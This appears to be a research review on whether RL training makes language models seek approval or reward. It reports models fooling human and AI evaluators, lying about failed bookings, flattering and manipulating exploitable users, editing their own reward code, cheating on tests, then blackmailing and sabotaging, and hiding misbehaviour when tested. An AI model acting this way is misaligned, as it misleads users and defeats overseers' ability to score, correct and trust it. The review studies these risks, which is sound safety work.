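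| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

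Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58 per cent, but only the trained model's got past the evaluators.

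The models fooled their evaluators, but the evaluators still wanted correct answers, and the models couldn't change that or tamper with the score. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often, so the original reward caused the problem. But the experiment doesn't show that the models wanted approval, because training would have reinforced a persuasive style of argument even in a model with no concept of an evaluator.

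### Convincing an AI judge

AI judges have a similar weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen.

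Zhou kept an unchanged copy of the original judge, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65 to 89 per cent, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. The errors also misled judges that had played no part in training. A panel of three judges from different companies accepted 55 per cent of them, even though all three had to agree.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem itself. A judge told to recalculate the answer still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers, but one that had to commit to its own answer before using the model's accepted only 1.2 per cent. This works only for problems that the judge can solve.

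Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 20 per cent of the time can gain up to 80 points by getting wrong answers approved. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was much higher and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Better judges slow the problem but may not stop it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against small judges eventually earned very high rewards from them, while a much stronger judge rated the same models lower and lower. The decline was less severe when the small judge reasoned before scoring. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one family of models, weaker judges were exploited faster. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*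 (2026) reports that training a model to debate a copy of itself in front of a weaker judge reduced exploitation of the judge's mistakes.

### Users who are easiest to please

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model might use what users tell it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

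Williams and colleagues describe these results as manipulation and deception, but the four settings involve different ways of gaining approval:

- **Booking.** A booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This fools the user. Sometimes the model instead talked the user out of the trip, which is manipulation because it changes what the user wants.
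- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them. It exploited their poor standards without having to change them.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. This too exploits a standard that the user already had.
- **Advice.** Users were undecided about a harmful act, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. This is manipulation of the evaluator, although Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic.

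In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users exploitable, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

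Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material, barely reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

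An approval-seeking model would single out gullible users, but training had directly rewarded this behaviour, so the model could have learned a rule that links certain descriptions of users to certain replies. However, the harmful behaviour spread to topics outside a model's training and often to other settings, which suggests something broader than a few memorised replies. When the researchers let one model write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning could be a rationalisation, so it is weak evidence for either good intentions or a hidden wish for approval.

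*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model singles out users only if it can tell what they want. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

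The original model sided with 34 per cent of the posters who were at fault, and training without validation-seekers left this share almost unchanged. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised that share by 3 to 4 points. The model could tell who was at fault at least as well as before, but it sided with everyone more readily. Asking to be told if they were wrong protected posters only slightly, as training raised the model's support for them by 11 points, compared with 13 for posters who made no request.

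The model's behaviour looks more like a general habit of agreement than an attempt to please each user, since a model attempting that would have been franker with users who asked for frankness, if it took their requests at face value. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead sided with users who wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. The same kind of reward can therefore produce general leniency or targeted flattery, depending on what information the model has about its users.

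An audience can reinforce behaviours other than flattery. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users behaved more harmfully as they performed better with these audiences.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

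The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so this case is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment would be.

Users' approval also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI had no test for flattery before release. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it largely because they did. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had relied on users' opinions both to train the model and to check the result, so a bias in those opinions could affect both.

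*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of this bias in ratings of real conversations with an AI assistant. Conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Some users might have changed their minds after seeing the consequences, as shoppers did in the experiment on hindsight feedback.

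OpenAI's account describes a model that pleased people, sometimes in ways that could change their emotional state. It doesn't show that the model stirred up anger to get better ratings, or that it had any goal involving ratings.

### How much flattery comes from ratings

Ratings can increase flattery even if the model has no goals at all. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed training that raises the probability of each answer according to its reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers, and every agreeing answer earns Δ more reward than every correcting one. If β measures how strongly training pursues reward, their formula gives a new share of

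p·e^(βΔ) / (p·e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

Training of this kind amplifies a tendency the model already has. With βΔ = 1, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time will agree 54 per cent of the time after training, and one that agreed 95 per cent of the time will agree 98 per cent of the time. A model that never agreed will not change.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. Reward models preferred agreement on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, flattery increased on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The language model's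 weights never changed, so it could not have acquired a new goal.

If ratings mostly amplify an existing tendency, much of the flattery must come from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After learning from example answers, the models already had flattery scores at least 92 per cent as high as they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions rose more in the final stage, where the reward came from checkable answers, than during preference training.

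Yang and colleagues found that models flatter people before they are trained on anyone's preferences, so flattery alone is poor evidence that a model has approval as its goal. These results don't rule out a larger role for ratings in the GPT-4o update, because the open models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model can try new answers and discover what users reward.

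### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), asked whether a model that learns to flatter people might go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model without the usual safety training on a series of increasingly serious tasks. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, who later reused the tasks, describe them in detail:

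1. The model earns reward for agreeing with a user's political views.
2. A user asks for a rating of some bad poems for a university application, and the model earns reward for a generous one.
3. A user asks whether everything on a checklist is done. Some items are not, but the model earns reward for recording that they are. This task has two versions.
4. A user asks how many training episodes have taken place. The model can't find out, but it comes across the code that calculates its reward and a test that protects the code. It can rewrite both.

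Denison and colleagues never trained the model on the last task. It still rewrote its own reward in some trials, fewer than 1 per cent, according to a review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Retraining the model not to exploit the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training it to be harmless. The review cautions that such an artificial series of tasks may never arise in ordinary training.

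The early tasks reward flattery, the checklist task rewards fooling the user, and the last task involves tampering with the score. As in the billing example, a model that wanted only approval would have no reason to tamper with it. The model's training may have produced a desire for reward instead, or only a habit of writing false values into files. The poem and checklist tasks required the model to write its answer to a file, so it had practised something similar.

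McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the training on GPT-4o mini, a model that had been through safety training. With a method similar to the original, it never edited its reward, and two of the three runs ended early because it produced too few successful examples to continue. The researchers then let the model see its reward and reflect on it between attempts when generating training examples. After this training, it edited its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely. In one such case it reasoned that the change would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score", which is more direct evidence of aiming at the score than the edit alone. But its instructions included the location of the code and the fact that it was in training.

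Even without any training, reflection raised the rate at which one of the more capable models falsified the checklist from almost zero to as much as 97 per cent. The researchers tried the reward-editing task on two weaker models, also with reflection and no training, and neither tampered.

### When cheating on tests spreads

Learning to exploit an evaluator may have serious results besides editing the reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), its main finding was that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviours, even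 though the models still cheated.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. The model could write the expected answers directly into its program, which fools the tests, or end the program before the tests ran, which stops the evaluator from judging the work. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to prevent monitoring, or to frame a colleague to gain influence. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, these models' misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. However, a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

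The reward for cheating was the same with or without permission, so a desire to pass the tests can't by itself explain the difference. Blackmailing someone or framing a colleague also wouldn't have helped the model pass a coding test. A more likely explanation is that cheating without permission teaches the model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. The experiment supports the worry that exploiting an evaluator can lead to worse behaviour. But it doesn't show a goal of winning approval turning into a goal of seizing reward, and none of the follow-up tests let the model edit its own reward.

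Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model a more favourable view of cheating before training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. Its answers then favoured cheating, even when challenged, but once it had learned to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor predictor of how later training will affect it. Højmark and colleagues used similar documents to study grader-following, but theirs taught new facts about coding style. Jose and Stastny found that documents steered later behaviour predictably when used to create a new association rather than overturn an old one.

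## Which kind of approval goal training would favour

Training responds to what a model does, so it can't separate two goals that produce the same behaviour. It can favour a goal that earns slightly more reward. The result also depends on what the model was like before training and on which finished models the developers release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these factors.

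### Goals that keep themselves in place

Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is the difference that removing it would make to what the model does. One way to measure this is

influence = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ normal action probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive when they differ. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to the patterns behind well-rewarded actions. A goal is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to bring about a particular result.

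Mallen and Shlegeris judge how strongly training would favour a goal by drawing a diagram of the causes that lead from a model's actions to its influence after release. They place the goal on the diagram and ask whether a model that pursued it competently would increase its own influence. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If its best method is to pass the tests, the logged number and the reward rise together, and training strengthens the goal. If it learns to edit the log directly, its reward no longer rises, and training no longer favours the goal.

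A bystander's approval works like the log. If the billing agent's goal were the finance director's approval, training would strengthen that goal only while the director and the rater liked the same work. Training would more reliably strengthen the goal of winning the rater's own approval, because that approval causes the recorded reward unless something alters the score.

Three kinds of model can do as well as possible under this sort of selection. A fitness-seeker wants influence after release, or a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that its influence would later help it achieve. The third has several narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward, perhaps one for each type of grader. Redwood Research includes "the score the reward-model would assign" among the targets of reward-seeking, so a model that seeks the approval of the evaluator who sets its reward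 is a fitness-seeker, one of several kinds with similar motives.

| Rival goal | When it leads to different behaviour from seeking the rater's approval |
|---|---|
| Recorded reward | The model can change the number without changing the rater's opinion |
| Return on a single action | Separate actions in an episode earn separate rewards |
| Influence in deployment | A high rating now would make developers less likely to release the model |

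All four goals lead to the same behaviour if the rater scores each episode once at the end, nobody can tamper with the score, and developers release the model with the best ratings.

The training algorithm can also matter, because many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20 per cent. Once an action reaches the limit, a better score brings no further reinforcement. Redwood Research points out that training might then favour a model that values high returns only up to a point over one that makes sacrifices for an occasional enormous return. By the same reasoning, training may favour wanting enough approval over wanting as much as possible.

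### Approval against recorded reward

In the billing example, flattering the rater earns a recorded reward of 9 and overwriting the score file earns 10. If the agent can overwrite the file in one episode out of 100, a reward-seeking model averages 9.01 and an approval-seeking model averages 9. This small advantage disappears if a monitor often blocks the overwriting, and a reward-seeking model that underestimates how often it will be blocked will earn less than the approval-seeking one.

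Because the two goals are so close, the model's starting tendencies could decide which one it learns. Mallen and Shlegeris expect these tendencies to matter because training does not fully optimise behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. Wanting to be well thought of is common in human writing, and wanting a number in a training algorithm is much less so. So when people rate a model's conversations, approval seems at least as likely a goal as recorded reward.

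Approval does less well when reward has several sources. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty, and only a program with a special exception can pass it. The reward model subtracts half a point for the exception and adds two points for a polished report.

| What the model wants | What it submits | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Total |
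|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A working program | Correct code, plain report | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| To pass every test | Code with the exception, plain report | 10 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| The reward model's approval | Correct code, polished report | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Recorded reward | Code with the exception, polished report | 10 | 8.5 | 18.5 |

The approval-seeker loses half a point because tests can't approve of its work. A model with two separate motives, one for passing tests and one for winning the reward model's approval, would earn the full 18.5 if it valued a point from the tests as much as a point from the reward model. That is the same score a desire for recorded reward would earn, so training can't favour one over the other.

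Similarly, when the reward model wrongly predicts what people would like, training favours scoring well on the reward model over satisfying people. When automatic tests supply the whole reward, human approval adds nothing to it, and the goal closest to approval that training can strengthen is passing whatever checks apply.

### Early correlations and varied training

A goal doesn't have to cause reward to spread during training. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation to divide the change in a trait's average strength into two parts:

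Δm̄ = Cov(w, m)/w̄ + E[w·Δm]/w̄

Here m is the strength of the trait in each member of a population, w is that member's reproductive success, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes in the trait from parent to offspring. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task correspond to the population, and w is how strongly training reinforces each attempt.

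If a model thinks about its rater in 10 per cent of its attempts, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such attempts by 1.2, their share rises to 11.8 per cent after one round and about 41 per cent after ten. The rise is the same whether thinking about the rater caused the better scores or merely accompanied them.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity at its twelfth layer. In one version, the researchers trained only the later layers, so the features themselves could not change and any shift in their average had to come from selection. The equation described the changes accurately. A feature's correlation with reward at the start of training was associated with the direction in which its average moved, though the size of the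 change varied.

These features are much simpler than goals, but the result suggests how a model could learn to seek approval first. A model may learn to please raters long before it can tamper with a score, and during that time what earns approval also earns reward. Mallen and Shlegeris add that early experience can limit what a model tries later. A model penalised a few times for a certain cheat may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

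Variety in training favours general goals. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without it. With enough variety, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

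A simple calculation gives a boundary of that shape. Suppose a general motive produces a share p of the successes in each of n environments, and a different narrow habit in each environment produces the rest. If every success strengthens whatever produced it by the same amount, the general motive gains np in total and each habit gains 1 − p. The general motive gains more than any one habit when n is greater than (1 − p)/p. If it starts out producing one success in 1,000, this takes at least 1,000 environments, and halving its starting share roughly doubles the number needed.

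*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

How training affects a desire for approval depends partly on whether the graders vary as well as the tasks. If people or imitations of people judge 400 of 1,000 environments and automatic tests judge the other 600, training can reinforce a desire for human approval only in the 400. It can reinforce a desire to do well by whatever is grading in all 1,000, so the desire for human approval would need to start out at least two and a half times as common to keep up. Mallen and Shlegeris note, however, that developers may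 use only a handful of reward functions. A model could then manage with one narrow motive for each, and wanting people's approval might be one of them.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. Grader-following grew during the o3 training run. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method to test the open model Olmo 3 before and after training on automatically checkable answers, and reported no such effect. The o3 run may have been longer or more varied, but we can't tell from these two results whether that explains the difference.

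### Learning not to get caught

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that almost every reward function now in use is "behaviourist", meaning that it depends only on a model's visible behaviour and its effects in the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Training rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently, since violations sometimes earn more reward, but it consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it". Byrnes therefore expects a capable model to learn the second rule. For the same reason, he expects a model that writes scientific papers to care more about impressing the graders than about writing good papers.

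This could happen even with a careful rater. In the billing example, suppose the rater finds 90 per cent of hidden bugs, and a polished report earns 8 if the bug stays hidden and 1 if the rater finds it. An agent that always hides bugs averages 1.7, far below the 6 for an honest fix. But an agent that knows which bugs the rater will miss, hides only those and fixes the rest averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. Penalties for bugs the rater catches don't remove this advantage.

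Byrnes therefore doubts that developers can solve the problem by setting traps and punishing models that fall for them. Such a model would be like a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but still wants to leave, and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open. He also doubts the argument that training will favour honesty because honesty is the simpler rule, since existing systems already learn exceptions, such as that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

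Rohin Shah replied in the comments that overseers only have to be good enough that the model can't exploit them systematically. He accused Byrnes of assuming that a hostile AI has flawless abilities while the AI systems that help overseers are full of weaknesses. Developers could begin with a trustworthy human and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Shah also argued that training rewards a grab for power only if it brings a benefit before the score arrives, which is usually soon.

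Byrnes accepted that helpful assistants could make a difference and rewrote part of his argument. He did not accept the point about time, because people make plans that span far longer than any reward they have experienced. He said his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan. He also stressed that his claim was about what a model would want to do if it were sure of success, and that the model might never get the opportunity.

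Shah's point about exploitation applies to the billing agent, which gains by hiding a bug only if it is likely enough to get away with it. A rater whose blind spots are hard to predict can therefore make honesty the better policy throughout training. Byrnes is right that this leaves the agent's motive open. We can't tell from its honesty in training whether it wanted to deserve approval or only to avoid losing it, so we don't know whether it would stay honest with a rater it could predict.

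Byrnes's alternative is a reward that also depends on the model's thoughts, as he believes human social instincts do. Another commenter objected that a model might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. Byrnes agreed that at least some rewards of this kind have the same problem.

### How far ahead the goal would look

Training could also favour either approval at the end of the episode or lasting approval. A forum post from March 2026 examined the same choice for reward, asking whether a model would want reward only for its current episode or also for other episodes and other copies of itself. The post gave tentative credences for near-future models, assuming that a model is one of these types of reward-seeker.

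| What the model wants | Credence |
|---|---:|
| Reward on the current episode | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, with no attempt to protect this goal from training | 20% |
| Reward beyond the episode, hiding this goal in training so that it survives | 25% |

The text that models learn from usually treats an AI as a single individual with one name, and developers train a consistent character into all its copies. A model may therefore start out caring about more than one episode. This loses it reward when episodes interact. If a separate episode rewards confessing its shortcuts, a model that wants later copies to keep using them has a reason to stay silent and forgo the reward. Copies that work on shared code but are scored separately lose reward by helping one another.

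Such losses either narrow the model's goal or teach it to act as if its goal were narrow. The authors think narrowing is somewhat more likely, because the wide and narrow goals differ only in scope and a small change in the weights might be enough to turn one into the other. They also doubt that near-future models will be good at protecting their goals. However, a model that hides a wider goal is more likely to pass developers' inspections, and a reward-seeker already has practice in thinking about oversight.

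These figures don't carry over directly to approval. When episodes don't interact, a model whose goal is reward over all time may do best by earning reward now, so training may not change its goal. But a model whose goal is lasting approval loses reward by refusing to flatter the rater, even in a completely isolated episode, so training can change its goal. Unless raters are hard to fool, models that openly pursue lasting approval should survive training less often than those that openly pursue lasting reward.

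However, the starting point may favour lasting approval more. People who want approval usually want a good reputation, which lasts beyond any one meeting, and the public forms opinions of an AI assistant over many conversations. But a paid rater who scores one answer and moves on gives the model little practice in keeping a reputation.

### Loyalty to a standard that nobody applies

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that models won't keep seeking a fixed evaluator's approval. If a model still seeks the approval of the 2023 raters and the 2024 raters have different standards, training in 2024 will correct it. This argument might seem to count equally against an idealised overseer, since nobody applies that overseer's standards either.

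But training corrects a model only where its choices get less reward than the alternatives. If the imagined evaluator and the current rater prefer different actions in a share d of episodes, and the model loses an average reward of L in those episodes, its average loss over all episodes is dL. If the imagined evaluator agrees with the current raters throughout training, d is zero and training leaves the goal in place.

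Suppose the 2023 raters miss hidden bugs, the 2024 raters find them, and flattery works on neither group. A model that seeks the approval of the 2023 raters sends the polished report in both years. The report scores 8 in 2023 but only 1 in 2024, when the honest fix would score 6, so training then works against the model's goal. A model that seeks the approval of an idealised overseer makes the honest fix in both years. In each such episode, it scores 2 points less than the polished report would in 2023 and loses nothing in 2024. Better raters therefore remove the training pressure against this goal, but the goal has to persist until those raters are used.

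Carlsmith's argument is therefore strong against outdated standards but weak against an ideal that the raters are moving towards. It also doesn't show which ideal training would favour. One overseer might want the model to obey its actual raters and another might want it to overrule them, yet the two might agree about every training task. Training would then not favour the goal of pleasing one overseer over the goal of pleasing the other, and more reward of the same kind wouldn't change that.

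A model also needs more reasoning to work out what an idealised overseer would like than what a rater will like. When the two evaluators agree, both goals earn the same reward, but Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training may favour goals that need less reasoning.

### Surviving the developers' checks

Developers test a finished model before releasing it, which adds another round of selection. Honest tests can expose a model that wants only a high rating now, but a model that wants lasting approval or influence in deployment has reason to pass them. Mallen and Shlegeris hope such checks will select for the goals developers intend, but warn that the checks may also select for competent schemers.

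The danger grows if developers keep retraining a model until it passes its tests. A model can learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them, which Mallen and Shlegeris think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Redwood Research expects competition to make this worse, because a company that keeps finding problems must release a visibly flawed model, train away the warning signs or fall behind. Approval goals that include the developers' opinion after the test are the most likely to survive this retraining.

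Methods such as MONA, which reward a step for its expected usefulness instead of its results, don't avoid this problem. Mallen and Shlegeris note that rewarding the process leaves schemers as fit as before, because a schemer can earn approval for each step as easily as any other model.

Selection also can't account for changes a model makes to its own goals by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls this the most important omission from the original account. A model that had learned to seek its raters' approval might reconsider whose approval was worth seeking, and settle on an idealised overseer's even if training had never rewarded it for caring about one.
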